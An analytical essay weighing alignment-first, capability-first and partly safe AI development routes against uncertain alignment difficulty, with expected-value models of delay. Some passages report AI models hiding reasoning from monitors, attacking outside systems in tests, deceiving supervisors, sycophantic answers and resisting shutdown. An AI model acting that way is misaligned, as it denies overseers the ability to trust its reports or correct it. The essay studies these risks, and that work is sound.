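# Choosing between alignment-first and capability-first AI development when the difficulty of alignment is unknown

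## The options and what is uncertain

A government or laboratory that could build an AI system far more capable than any now in use has to decide whether to build it at once or wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer but delays any benefits. The choice matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, because a mistake there could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, either of which is called an existential catastrophe. An AI system is aligned if its goals and behaviour are what its makers, or humanity, intend. Alignment difficulty is the amount of time, effort and new understanding that people need before they can build a superintelligence without catastrophe, and nobody knows how great it is. If alignment is easy, a long wait adds little safety, and people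 die whom the system could have saved. Launching quickly could do irreparable damage if alignment is very difficult.

### Three routes

Developers who follow an alignment-first strategy hold back capability until they are highly confident that they can achieve full value alignment, which would let a system far more capable than people act on its own judgement with good results. In a 2015 talk quoted in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people should not expect to keep a superintelligence locked up forever, so it has to share their values by the time it gets out. Holding back may be one laboratory's private decision or a worldwide ban. In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called for a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI, although Bostrom, in *Optimal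 Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

Aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, would take extra time even for a developer in a hurry. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, an article on the alignment theory website Arbital, estimates the minimum delay. It compares a project that cuts every corner with one that hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%, and argues that the careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It supports this with analogies, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software that cost 100 times the usual amount per line. These analogies make some delay plausible but are weak evidence of its length, which could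 be far above the minimum.

Under a capability-first strategy, developers build more capable systems as soon as possible and fix alignment faults as they appear. Much of engineering has worked this way. The benefits arrive early, and engineers learn from real systems, while alignment-first researchers have to reason about systems that do not exist yet. The strategy assumes that someone will still be able to fix a fault after it appears. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argues that the first serious failure at a dangerous level of intelligence would kill everyone, so there is only one critical try. He thinks people could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries.

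A partly safe route is a slower path that relies on limited alignment, limited systems or staged development instead of full value alignment. Limited alignment is just enough for a system to do bounded tasks safely under human direction. Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* argues that any substitute for aligned AI must be easier or safer to get than the easiest useful form of alignment, and that success with it must open a way out of the larger danger. For example, engineers could seal a system inside three layers of simulation and let it output only proofs of given theorems, which a separate program then checks. That might be quite safe, but nobody has a list of theorems whose proofs would stop a careless developer elsewhere.

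Real proposals mix the routes. Bostrom's formula for many of the cases he models is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI exists, then pausing briefly before full deployment. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay from an online forum, sketches another mixture, in which whoever first has a superhuman system that follows instructions declares a global moratorium on further AGI and uses the system to enforce it. They would then use the system to work on value alignment, and launch an autonomous superintelligence only at the end. That plan starts on a partly safe route and finishes with an alignment-first condition.

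### Limited and full value alignment

Yudkowsky's stock example of a bounded task is for an AI system to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cells though not to the molecules, and then do nothing else. No laboratory can do this today, so the system has to be very capable. Its makers must also have managed to direct it at only this task and make it stop when the task is done, but it does not need a view on how people ought to live.

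The option at the far end is coherent extrapolated volition, an idea Yudkowsky published in 2004. Such a system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better, then act on it without waiting for orders. If it misunderstood some part of human values, the error would affect everything it did afterwards, and nobody would be in charge of correcting it. The strawberry system, by contrast, could misunderstand most of ethics and still produce its plate of strawberries without destroying the world.

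The strawberry example has a weakness. Nearly two people die every second, so a system that cared about people would have a reason to keep acting after the strawberries were on the plate. A system might therefore be safe for bounded work partly because it is indifferent to most of what matters, and limited alignment is not necessarily a step toward full alignment.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why a limited, task-directed AGI may be easier to align. The system can ask its users what they meant, before and during the work. It needs only as much power as the task requires, and the task eventually ends. A description of "cure cancer" that rules out killing the patients is hard to write, but it may be simpler than a description of everything people value. The article suggests that these advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".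 It also warns that users control something enormously powerful for as long as they use it, and may be tempted to misuse it.

Even people who favour the partly safe route disagree about how much easier it is than building an autonomous system. One commenter on the article thinks an autonomous system is probably much harder to build, but gives some probability to the case where nearly all the difficulty is common to both and the last step adds about 1%. The partly safe route would then save almost no time. Yudkowsky, in his list in MIRI's essay, is more pessimistic about both. He thinks human values are too complicated to teach on a first try. He finds a system that lets people correct it or switch it off slightly less hopeless, but he expects any capable goal-directed system to tend to resist this, because it cannot finish its work once it is switched off.

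Carlsmith draws a different distinction in confusingly similar terms. He calls a system "fully aligned" if no physically possible input would make it misbehave because of a problem with its objectives. It is "practically aligned" if it does not misbehave in this way on the inputs it will actually receive. A cleaning robot that shuts down whenever it meets something unforeseen could be fully aligned in his sense but fall far short of full value alignment, since it could know nothing of its owner's politics. The distinction matters to anyone on a partly safe route because merely practical alignment holds only while people can predict or control the system's inputs.

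### Four quantities

Bostrom likens the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease who can have a risky operation now or later. The operation may kill at once. A more skilful surgeon may become available, but the disease may kill first, and a cure would bring many more years in better health. Comparisons of the three routes turn on the corresponding quantities for AI:

- Launch risk is the probability that launching superintelligence at a given time causes an existential catastrophe.
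- Safety progress is the rate at which further work lowers launch risk. Bostrom expects it to be uneven: moderate before AGI exists, very fast for some weeks or months once researchers have the real system to study (he calls this a "safety windfall"), and slower after that.
- Background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from other causes while superintelligence is not in use. Bostrom's basic model has each person facing a 1 in 40 chance of death every year, which gives an average of 40 years still to live.
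- The value of success is how much better things would go after a safe launch than without one. Bostrom assumes, among other things, that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

The forum essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* traces the distinction between a one-off danger and one that builds up year by year to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom called the one-off danger "step risk", and the philosopher Toby Ord later called it "transition risk".

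As a hypothetical example, suppose a launch has a 20% risk of failure today and an 18% risk after another year of safety work. Someone who wants above all to live to see a successful launch has an 80% chance if it happens now. If that person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during the year, waiting gives them a chance just under 80% (0.975 × 0.82), so the extra work gains them nothing. If we instead count only dangers that would end humanity's prospects, and assume a 1 in 1,000 risk of these per year, waiting raises the chance of success from 80% to nearly 82% (0.999 × 0.82), so waiting is better.

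The two calculations use the same launch risk and safety progress but differ over whose losses count. On the person-affecting view, people should judge a policy by its effects on those who already exist, so ordinary deaths during the wait weigh heavily. The impersonal view counts all possible future lives, including those of people who may never be born, so it matters mainly whether humanity survives. The comparison with surgery for a fatal condition suits the person-affecting view better, because every living person will die, but it is much less clear that humanity will die out. Bostrom's paper considers only existing people, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that choosing the best timeline overall would also require considering other important factors.

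How much a safe launch would improve life matters most when the alternative is never to launch, or to wait a long time. If the improvement would be modest, the ordinary years before launch are a large part of what is at stake, and risking them looks foolish. But those years matter little compared with the chance of a safe launch that would bring centuries of good life.

### Why alignment difficulty is unknown

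Nobody can test a superintelligence, because none exists. Researchers work on weaker systems and on theory, and have to guess which results will apply to a superintelligence. They have drawn up scales of how difficult alignment could be, but have not agreed where the real problem falls on them.

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe vary widely. In April 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions at about 5%. He called the figure highly unstable and raised it to more than 10% a year later. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who works on making the AI company Anthropic's systems safe, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. Yudkowsky regards disaster as close to certain on the present course. These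 figures are informed judgements rather than measurements. They are also not estimates of launch risk. Carlsmith's, for instance, also reflects the chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070.

Experience with current AI may make alignment look easier than it is. In Yudkowsky's account, some faults appear only above a certain level of ability. For example, a system has to be fairly sophisticated before it can behave well in order to deceive its testers. He guesses that about half of the faults would appear only after systems had begun to deceive, though he more or less admits that this figure is a placeholder. Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra give the worry some support. Hindustan Times describes how the model can fill its written reasoning with irrelevant text and still answer correctly. In tests of whether it would take destructive actions when pushed, it left out much of its reasoning,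 most of all when it had been told about the monitoring. Clean-looking reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of good goals than it used to be, though these results do not show that Astra has bad ones.

Current systems may also make alignment look harder than it is. In the summer of 2026, several laboratories' models attacked outside computer systems during testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to admitting that such incidents were avoidable errors. A contractor had told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation but had left them connected to the internet. Such errors are better evidence of haste than of how hard alignment is. This explanation fits OpenAI's case less well, because its model had recognized that the company it was attacking was real. If Bostrom is right about the safety windfall, slow progress now is also a poor guide to what researchers could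 do once they have the real system to study.

### Origins of the debate

Yudkowsky and Bostrom set out the main positions in the 2000s. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and his essay on extrapolated volition in 2004. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. His *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide readership and concluded that reducing existential risk is humanity's principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular perspective. The dispute became public in 2023, when hundreds of scientists endorsed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. By September 2026 it had divided industry and government in the United States. According to Hindustan Times, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all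 called for a slower race; President Trump answered that only China would win from a slowdown, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that laboratories wanting to slow down needed nobody's approval.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had paused some of its own training in September, proposed the same day that society limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and said it would rather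 never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Both companies still intend to build more capable systems, and neither has made full value alignment the condition for doing so.

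## How much delay a better outcome is worth

Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least a month, but waiting for full value alignment could take decades. Whether that is too long depends on how much is lost with each year of delay and how much better the outcome would be. Bostrom (2003) made the best-known estimate of that loss in *Astronomical Waste*, as part of his argument that even a very long delay can be worthwhile.

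### The cost of a year

Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he estimates has 10¹³ stars. Machines around each star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, using technology that engineers have outlined but not built. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or 10³⁶ per year.

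The paper also gives the loss as about 10²⁹ lives per second. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the figure should be nearer 3 × 10²⁸, and Bostrom has rounded up. For readers who doubt that simulated people would count, he also estimates the loss for biological humans only. Ten billion of them around each star would make 10²³ people at a time, so a year's delay loses 10²¹ lives, or about 30 trillion per second.

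Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

He does not show the calculation. Suppose the good future will last until a fixed date T years from now, with every year equally valuable, and the chance of reaching it is p. Starting now has an expected value of p × T. Waiting d years to raise that chance by one percentage point has an expected value of (p + 0.01) × (T − d). The two are equal when d = 0.01 × T ÷ (p + 0.01). Since p + 0.01 cannot be more than 1, the break-even delay for a future of a billion years is at least 10 million years, as Bostrom claims. If the chance of success rises from 80% to 81%,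 the break-even delay is about 12 million years.

The number of lives per year cancels out of this calculation, so Bostrom's conclusion about delay depends only on the future being very long. It would hold without the simulated minds and distant stars that make the loss sound vast, for a modest population that never left the solar system but lasted as long.

Two other assumptions matter much more. The first is that waiting carries no other dangers. If there is a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of an existential catastrophe from some other cause, the same percentage point is worth about 12 years of waiting instead of 12 million. The second is that distant years count as much as near ones. Bostrom says that the loss from delay would still be enormous with some discounting of the future, and that utilitarians usually reject discounting in moral questions. But a constant discount rate of 3% a year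 would cut the acceptable delay to about five months.

The figure of 10 million years illustrates how little lost time matters on the impersonal view, and is not advice to wait that long. According to *Astronomical waste*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom used the phrase in his paper's title to mean what is lost through delay, but many authors now use it for the loss of the future through extinction, which is the other half of his argument.

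### People who die waiting

On the person-affecting view, almost none of these future lives count in the choice between policies. Any policy with large effects changes when people meet and have children, so different policies lead to different people being alive a century from now. Those people are not worse off under the policy that was chosen, because they would not have existed under another.

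In 2003 Bostrom thought the result depended on how long people now alive might live. If none of them will survive to benefit from very advanced technology, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. He compared this loss in scale to poverty and disease, so preventing extinction would be one important cause among several. But because technological forecasts have a poor record, he thought it overconfident to put the chance of radical life extension within current lifetimes below 1%. People who might live for an extremely long time have more to lose from extinction. They also have a reason to hurry, since they gain nothing if humanity reaches the better future after they have died.

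Bostrom works out this second case in his 2026 paper. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a successful launch raises life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, an immediate launch increases it on average unless the risk of killing everyone is above 97% (1 − 40/1,400). That threshold applies only if the alternative is never to launch.

The table shows the longest delay worth accepting to raise the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 81%. The figures for existing people are based only on whether they live to see a safe launch.

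| What counts | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|
| All future lives, over a billion years, with no other dangers | about 12 million years |
| All future lives, with a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of another existential catastrophe | about 12 years |
| All future lives, discounted at 3% a year | about 5 months |
| Existing people, at the present number of deaths | about 20 months |
| Existing people, each with Bostrom's 1 in 40 yearly chance of death | about 6 months |

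The last two rows differ because Bostrom's basic model exaggerates the harm of a short wait. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 40 implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people now alive will die decades from now, when they are old. The models that compute a best launch date start from death rates like these, so the choice of rate can change the result.

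Living people also have conflicting interests. Bostrom expects people who are old, ill or very poor to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose if it fails and may not survive a long wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of social policy do, usually shortens the best delay further. The best delay becomes much longer, however, if about seventy years makes a full life and further years add little, because a launch then offers little to the old while still putting the young at great risk. Bostrom rejects this idea, partly because of a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but the researchers did not ask whether the patients would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

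Better medicine would reduce the number of people who die while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. About as many lives would then be lost during a 50-year wait as are lost now during a wait of less than ten years. If limited AI systems could deliver such treatments, a partly safe route would save many of the people whose deaths are the main argument against waiting for full alignment.

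Critics on the forum LessWrong objected that Bostrom's calculation leaves out much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children and the survival of the world. Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct as a whole. He treats it as one part of a more complicated ethics, or as one group in a "moral parliament" whose members vote on behalf of different theories.

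### What full alignment adds to survival

All these calculations treat success as a single outcome. But people might survive alongside a superintelligence whose values were only partly right. A long wait for full value alignment makes sense only if that future would be much worse than a fully aligned one.

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the systems that shape it inherit human morality in detail, along with the standards people use to revise it. He considers what would happen if designers got everything right except one thing. Without anything like boredom, for example, a powerful system might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness first among the things whose loss, even singly, he thinks would destroy most of the future's expected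 value.

Some readers doubt that boredom is so special, since any capable mind may have a reason to explore. Fruit flies and coastguards both search in short moves broken by occasional long ones because this pattern is efficient. But a mind that explores only to find the best option can stop once it has found it. A better reply is that the fragility argument applies mainly to systems that push their goals to extremes. A system that pursued a slightly wrong idea of honesty in moderation might behave much as people would like. Yudkowsky also says that people might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only the three qualities on his list, which is a far lower standard than inheriting human morality in detail, though he calls the list itself a fool's errand.

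No two people have exactly the same values. If the fragility argument is right and small differences in values are enough to make a future worthless, a superintelligence perfectly aligned with one person could be a disaster by everyone else's standards. Fragility therefore makes full value alignment more valuable but also makes it harder to say whose values the system should have.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even futures people approve of could miss most of the value that was possible. The paper values extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. It defines the values in between by gambles, so a future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A "mostly-great" future is worth at least 0.5.

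Their main example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, with no war, restored nature and very little animal suffering. They think this society could still lose most of its potential value through a single mistake, which nobody living there would necessarily notice. Its citizens might treat the digital minds they own as software, although those minds can feel. They might be wrong about what makes a life go well, or settle one solar system when a galaxy of good lives would have been billions of times better.

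This could happen if a future's value is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The published figures match this model with five factors. The average future is then worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. By my calculation, only about 1.5% of futures reach half of 0.48. But the model assumes that the factors are independent. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds would probably also think carefully about suffering, and if successes tend to occur together, very good futures are more common than the model suggests.

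Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider how hard it is to reach a great future under the main kinds of moral theory. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Under many theories that cap value, a tiny proportion of suffering across a vast civilisation keeps it below the halfway mark. Great futures are easy to reach under a theory that caps only humanity's own contribution and subtracts the bad from the good before applying the cap. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such a theory implausible, partly because a very small change in the balance of good and bad could then take a future from no better than extinction to nearly perfect.

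They admit that their conclusion is hard to believe. It implies that people should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to many futures that seem wonderful, even if those were guaranteed. A reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best need not be barren, since our own world with all the harm removed might be worth that little. People could also reach a near-best future by deliberately working towards it, even if few possible futures are that good. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, put most hope in partial moral agreement combined with trade between people who want different things, though threats and extortion could undo the gains.

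None of this directly measures the value of full alignment. A superintelligence that did exactly what its makers intended could make their moral mistakes permanent, and a less capable system that left people in charge might give them time to discover those mistakes. According to a summary of William MacAskill's *Better Futures*, the series that includes both essays, he recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself toward a near-best future. The value of full alignment therefore depends on whether people can improve a partly aligned future later.

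Suppose a fully aligned future is worth 1, a partly aligned one is worth v, and people will later make the partly aligned future fully aligned with probability r. Ignoring the delay before any improvement, the partly aligned future has an expected value of v + r(1 − v). The premium for full alignment is the difference between 1 and this value, which is (1 − v)(1 − r).

| Value of the partly aligned future | Premium if nobody can improve it | Premium with a 50% chance of improvement | Premium with a 90% chance of improvement |
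|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Suppose a partly safe route has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while waiting for full alignment has a 60% chance because things could go wrong during the wait. Waiting is better only if the premium is more than one third, as it is in three of the nine cases in the table. If both routes are equally safe apart from a background risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, a premium of 0.5 justifies waiting almost 700 years for full alignment, and a premium of 0.02 justifies waiting about 20 years.

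The first and last rows use Moorhouse and MacAskill's values for common-sense utopia, which are 0.0001 on a theory with no ceiling on value and 0.8 on theories with a low ceiling. Averaging one theory of the first kind and two of the second with equal weight gives about 0.53, but the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how to put the theories on a common scale. They show this by comparing two options. The cautious one has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious option is far better on one common scale, nearly equal on another and clearly worse on a third.

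A better outcome would probably add little for people now alive, because a partly aligned system that cured ageing and ended poverty would already give them most of what they could hope for. In 2003 Bostrom pointed out that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money. But Bostrom also thought that longer lives and greater mental powers might keep adding to well-being when more money does not.

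### Objections to expected value

Some philosophers distrust any argument in which a tiny chance of something vast outweighs everything else. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, value is proportional to resources, so a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is more than 100,000 times as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to the solar system, yet almost nobody would choose the gamble. Putting a ceiling on value, the obvious remedy, may not help. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilisations, humanity's share is so small that value is again nearly proportional to resources. If it applies only to the difference humanity makes, the theory can rank one option above another that has a better chance of reaching every level of overall value.

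The argument for waiting can work without tiny probabilities or an astronomically valuable future. Bostrom relies on tiny probabilities when he claims that even the slightest effect on survival outweighs any effect on timing, and when he suggests that a 1% chance of living for billions of years could settle what living people should want. But a 20% risk at launch is not tiny, and neither is a reduction of one percentage point. Suppose waiting raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 81%, but takes so long that everyone now alive dies first. Living people lose an 80% chance of the benefits, and future generations' chance rises by one percentage point. With no other dangers, the wait is worthwhile if humanity's future is worth more than 80 times the benefits to people now alive. Many people who reject Bostrom's numbers could accept that valuation.

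A different worry is that nobody can predict effects so far away. Even the near-term effects of a pause are uncertain, and Bostrom lists many ways it could backfire. A pause could push the work into secret programmes or toward less careful developers, or let computing power build up so that progress is more sudden when it resumes. Enforcing it might require a dangerous amount of state control. Any of these could increase the risk from AI.

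Survival is easier to reason about than most long-term effects, because people only need to know whether a policy makes extinction more or less likely in the coming decades, and whether future lives will be worth living on average, which Bostrom considers an undemanding assumption. The extra value placed on full alignment is harder to defend, because it requires comparing kinds of society that nobody has seen. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that it is very hard to think clearly about the value of the future at all, and that biases easily affect such judgements. I therefore trust the argument for delay as a way to avoid extinction much more than any estimate of how much better a fully aligned future would be than a partly aligned one.

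The objection from consent would stand even if all the numbers were right. A heart patient agrees to an operation, but nobody has asked eight billion people whether they accept the risk of a launch. An expected-value calculation also leaves out who bears the losses. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can stand for the fraction of the population that dies. His 97% threshold then implies that a launch killing 97% of people and giving the rest 1,400 years each would roughly break even. He does not say that such a launch would be acceptable, and he warns that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström is 58, so his life expectancy gives him more reason than most to want an early launch, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

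Defenders of expected value can answer that a ban on all risk without consent would forbid driving and most industry, and that people who die of cancer during a pause did not agree to the pause either. But a laboratory that launches a lethal system kills people, whereas one that waits fails to save them from diseases it did not cause. Most moral traditions treat killing as worse, and on those views the objection counts more heavily against launching than against waiting. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, a moral theory can rank outcomes by value without always requiring people to bring about the best one, so people who accept the objection could still use expected value to choose among the policies that respect others' rights. A public vote would come closer to consent than a laboratory's own decision, but a launch would still expose everyone who voted against it to the risk of death.

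## Choosing when the difficulty of alignment is unknown

The calculations so far took the chance of a successful launch as given, but that chance depends on how difficult alignment is. Several researchers have built scales of difficulty to make this question more exact. With a scale, people can say how likely they think each degree of difficulty is and what each route would achieve at that degree.

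### Measures of difficulty

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) and impossible. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum essay, tries to quantify this scale in person-years of work. It estimates that steam engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between 1700 and 1900, mostly by boiler inspectors, and that rocketry took about 3.5 million up to the end of Apollo. AI safety has had between 3,600 and 27,000 so far, and the author guesses that the job is 10% to 20% done. If the total so far is 10,000, the essay's central figure, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, which is more than steam engine safety took but less than 3% of the total for rocketry.

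These numbers are shaky because the author got them by questioning language models, whose ranges for AI safety did not always overlap. Person-years also measure only difficulty that more staff can overcome. Mathematicians have spent perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, far less than Apollo took, and have not solved it because they lack an idea.

The "alignment tax" measures the difficulty of alignment in time. It is the number of years until AGI if nobody built it before being more than 95% confident that it was safe, divided by the number of years until AGI on the present course. If AGI is ten years away on the present course, a tax of 1.1 means one extra year and a tax of 2 means ten. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly trivial would put the tax close to 1. The plans of the leading laboratories make sense if the tax is perhaps 1.1 to 1.5, and many MIRI researchers would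 consider 2 or more a serious possibility. But the ratio also depends on how fast capability advances. If safety needs five extra years, the tax is 1.25 when AGI is 20 years away and 3.5 when it is two years away, although alignment is equally difficult in both cases.

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) measures difficulty by the least advanced method that would align a transformative system, meaning one powerful enough to change the world's situation.

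| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, because systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions |
| 2 | Careful training on people's ratings of the system's behaviour (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) |
| 3 | Extra ratings from an AI system that imitates human judgement (constitutional AI) |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise work they could not check unaided |
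| 5 | Better oversight methods, which aligned AI systems help to invent |
| 6 | Oversight that also looks inside the system for signs of deception |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | A theory, complete in advance, of how systems generalise from their training |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning, the method behind current systems |
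| 10 | Nothing, because aligning a superintelligence is impossible |

Above level 3, good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment, because a system that earns perfect ratings from people has probably learned to produce whatever people rate highly. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a follow-up from 2024, describes an assistant that is truthful about everything its supervisors can check. When someone asks it whether a new economic policy will raise the deficit, it gives the answer they would like to hear, because nobody can verify it for years. At level 6, a system with a long-term aim of its own would tell the truth even about the deficit, since people would eventually catch the lie, and would wait for a better opportunity to pursue its aim.

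Another break comes after level 7, at what Nate Soares calls a "sharp left turn". Beyond it, systems gain ability so suddenly that methods tested on weaker systems stop working, and nobody can safely experiment on the stronger ones.

The levels are in order but not evenly spaced. Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. Systems may also require higher levels as they improve. In 2023 he thought GPT-4 needed about level 2 or 3, which was roughly what laboratories were doing, but that its successor might need level 5.

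A method can be "enough" if it works on systems of any intelligence, or if it works only on a system that can reduce the danger from other AI, for instance by strengthening computer security or doing alignment research. The follow-up uses the weaker standard. It also reports Stephen McAleese's suggestion to plot the difficulty of the necessary tasks on one axis and the difficulty of aligning a system to do them on another, but rejects it because people who are pessimistic about one tend to be pessimistic about the other. That correlation is only between people's opinions, and the partly safe route depends on treating the two difficulties separately. If modest tasks can protect the world, limited alignment is enough, even if full value alignment is at level 9.

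### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the range more coarsely. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods such as RLHF are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but people can avoid it with a great deal of scientific and engineering work. In pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves or give it values, so they should not build one.

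The company planned to turn to policy problems if alignment proved easy, develop safe training methods in the intermediate case, and try to prove the danger and raise the alarm in the pessimistic case. It also said that developers should always act as if they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence against it. That evidence may be hard to get, because the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

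Senior staff at the company have since written that the question is still open. Evan Hubinger argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo program and that little evidence so far rules this out, though he doubts it is as hard as P versus NP. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science there, was more hopeful two months later. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable, partly because people need only align an AI researcher as good as themselves, which could then work on aligning superintelligence. But he agrees that aligning systems whose work people cannot understand is still unsolved.

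### A worked example

All the figures in the table below are invented for illustration. Each is the chance of a good outcome, minus the losses from delay. The easy, middling and hard worlds correspond roughly to levels 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10.

| Route | Easy world | Middling world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-first | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Partly safe | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Alignment-first | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

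Alignment-first developers do worst in the easy world because they wait for assurance they do not need. Their figure of 0.45 in the hard world has to cover both a solution that takes decades and a lasting decision not to build, because at level 10 no solution exists.

We can compare the routes by multiplying each figure by the probability of its world and adding the results for each route. For someone who gives the three worlds probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, the partly safe route scores 0.60 × 0.93 + 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.823.

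| Probability of easy / middling / hard world | Capability-first | Partly safe | Alignment-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 4% / 1% | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.844 |
| 60% / 35% / 5% | 0.711 | 0.823 | 0.813 |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.599 | 0.700 | 0.755 |

Each route is best in one row, although the easy world is the most likely in every row. A government that planned only for the most likely world would always choose capability-first. With the beliefs in the last row, it would do almost 16 percentage points worse than if it had chosen alignment-first.

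The choice between capability-first and the partly safe route depends mostly on the middling world, where the gap between them is 0.35. If the hard world has a 1% chance, capability-first is ahead only if the middling world's chance is below about 5%. The choice between the partly safe route and alignment-first depends mostly on the hard world. In the second row, moving just over two percentage points of probability from the easy world to the hard one puts alignment-first ahead. Hardly anyone could tell whether their own belief in the hard world was nearer to 5% or 8%.

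People's beliefs differ by much more than that. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes four typical outlooks. Many laboratories think alignment is probably easy, safety organisations tend to spread their probability across the range of difficulty, and advocates of a pause expect alignment to be very hard or impossible. Some alignment researchers expect it to be either easy or very hard, with little chance of anything between. The partly safe route needs problems that partial safeguards can solve, so if there is no chance of a middling world, it is never the best option in this table. Capability-first is then best until the hard world's probability reaches about 19%, and alignment-first is best above that.

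*Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, written by a critic of the company, gives a probability of at least about 60% that aligning superintelligence is very hard. If "very hard" corresponds to the hard world, alignment-first leads by more than 0.20 however the remaining probability is divided.

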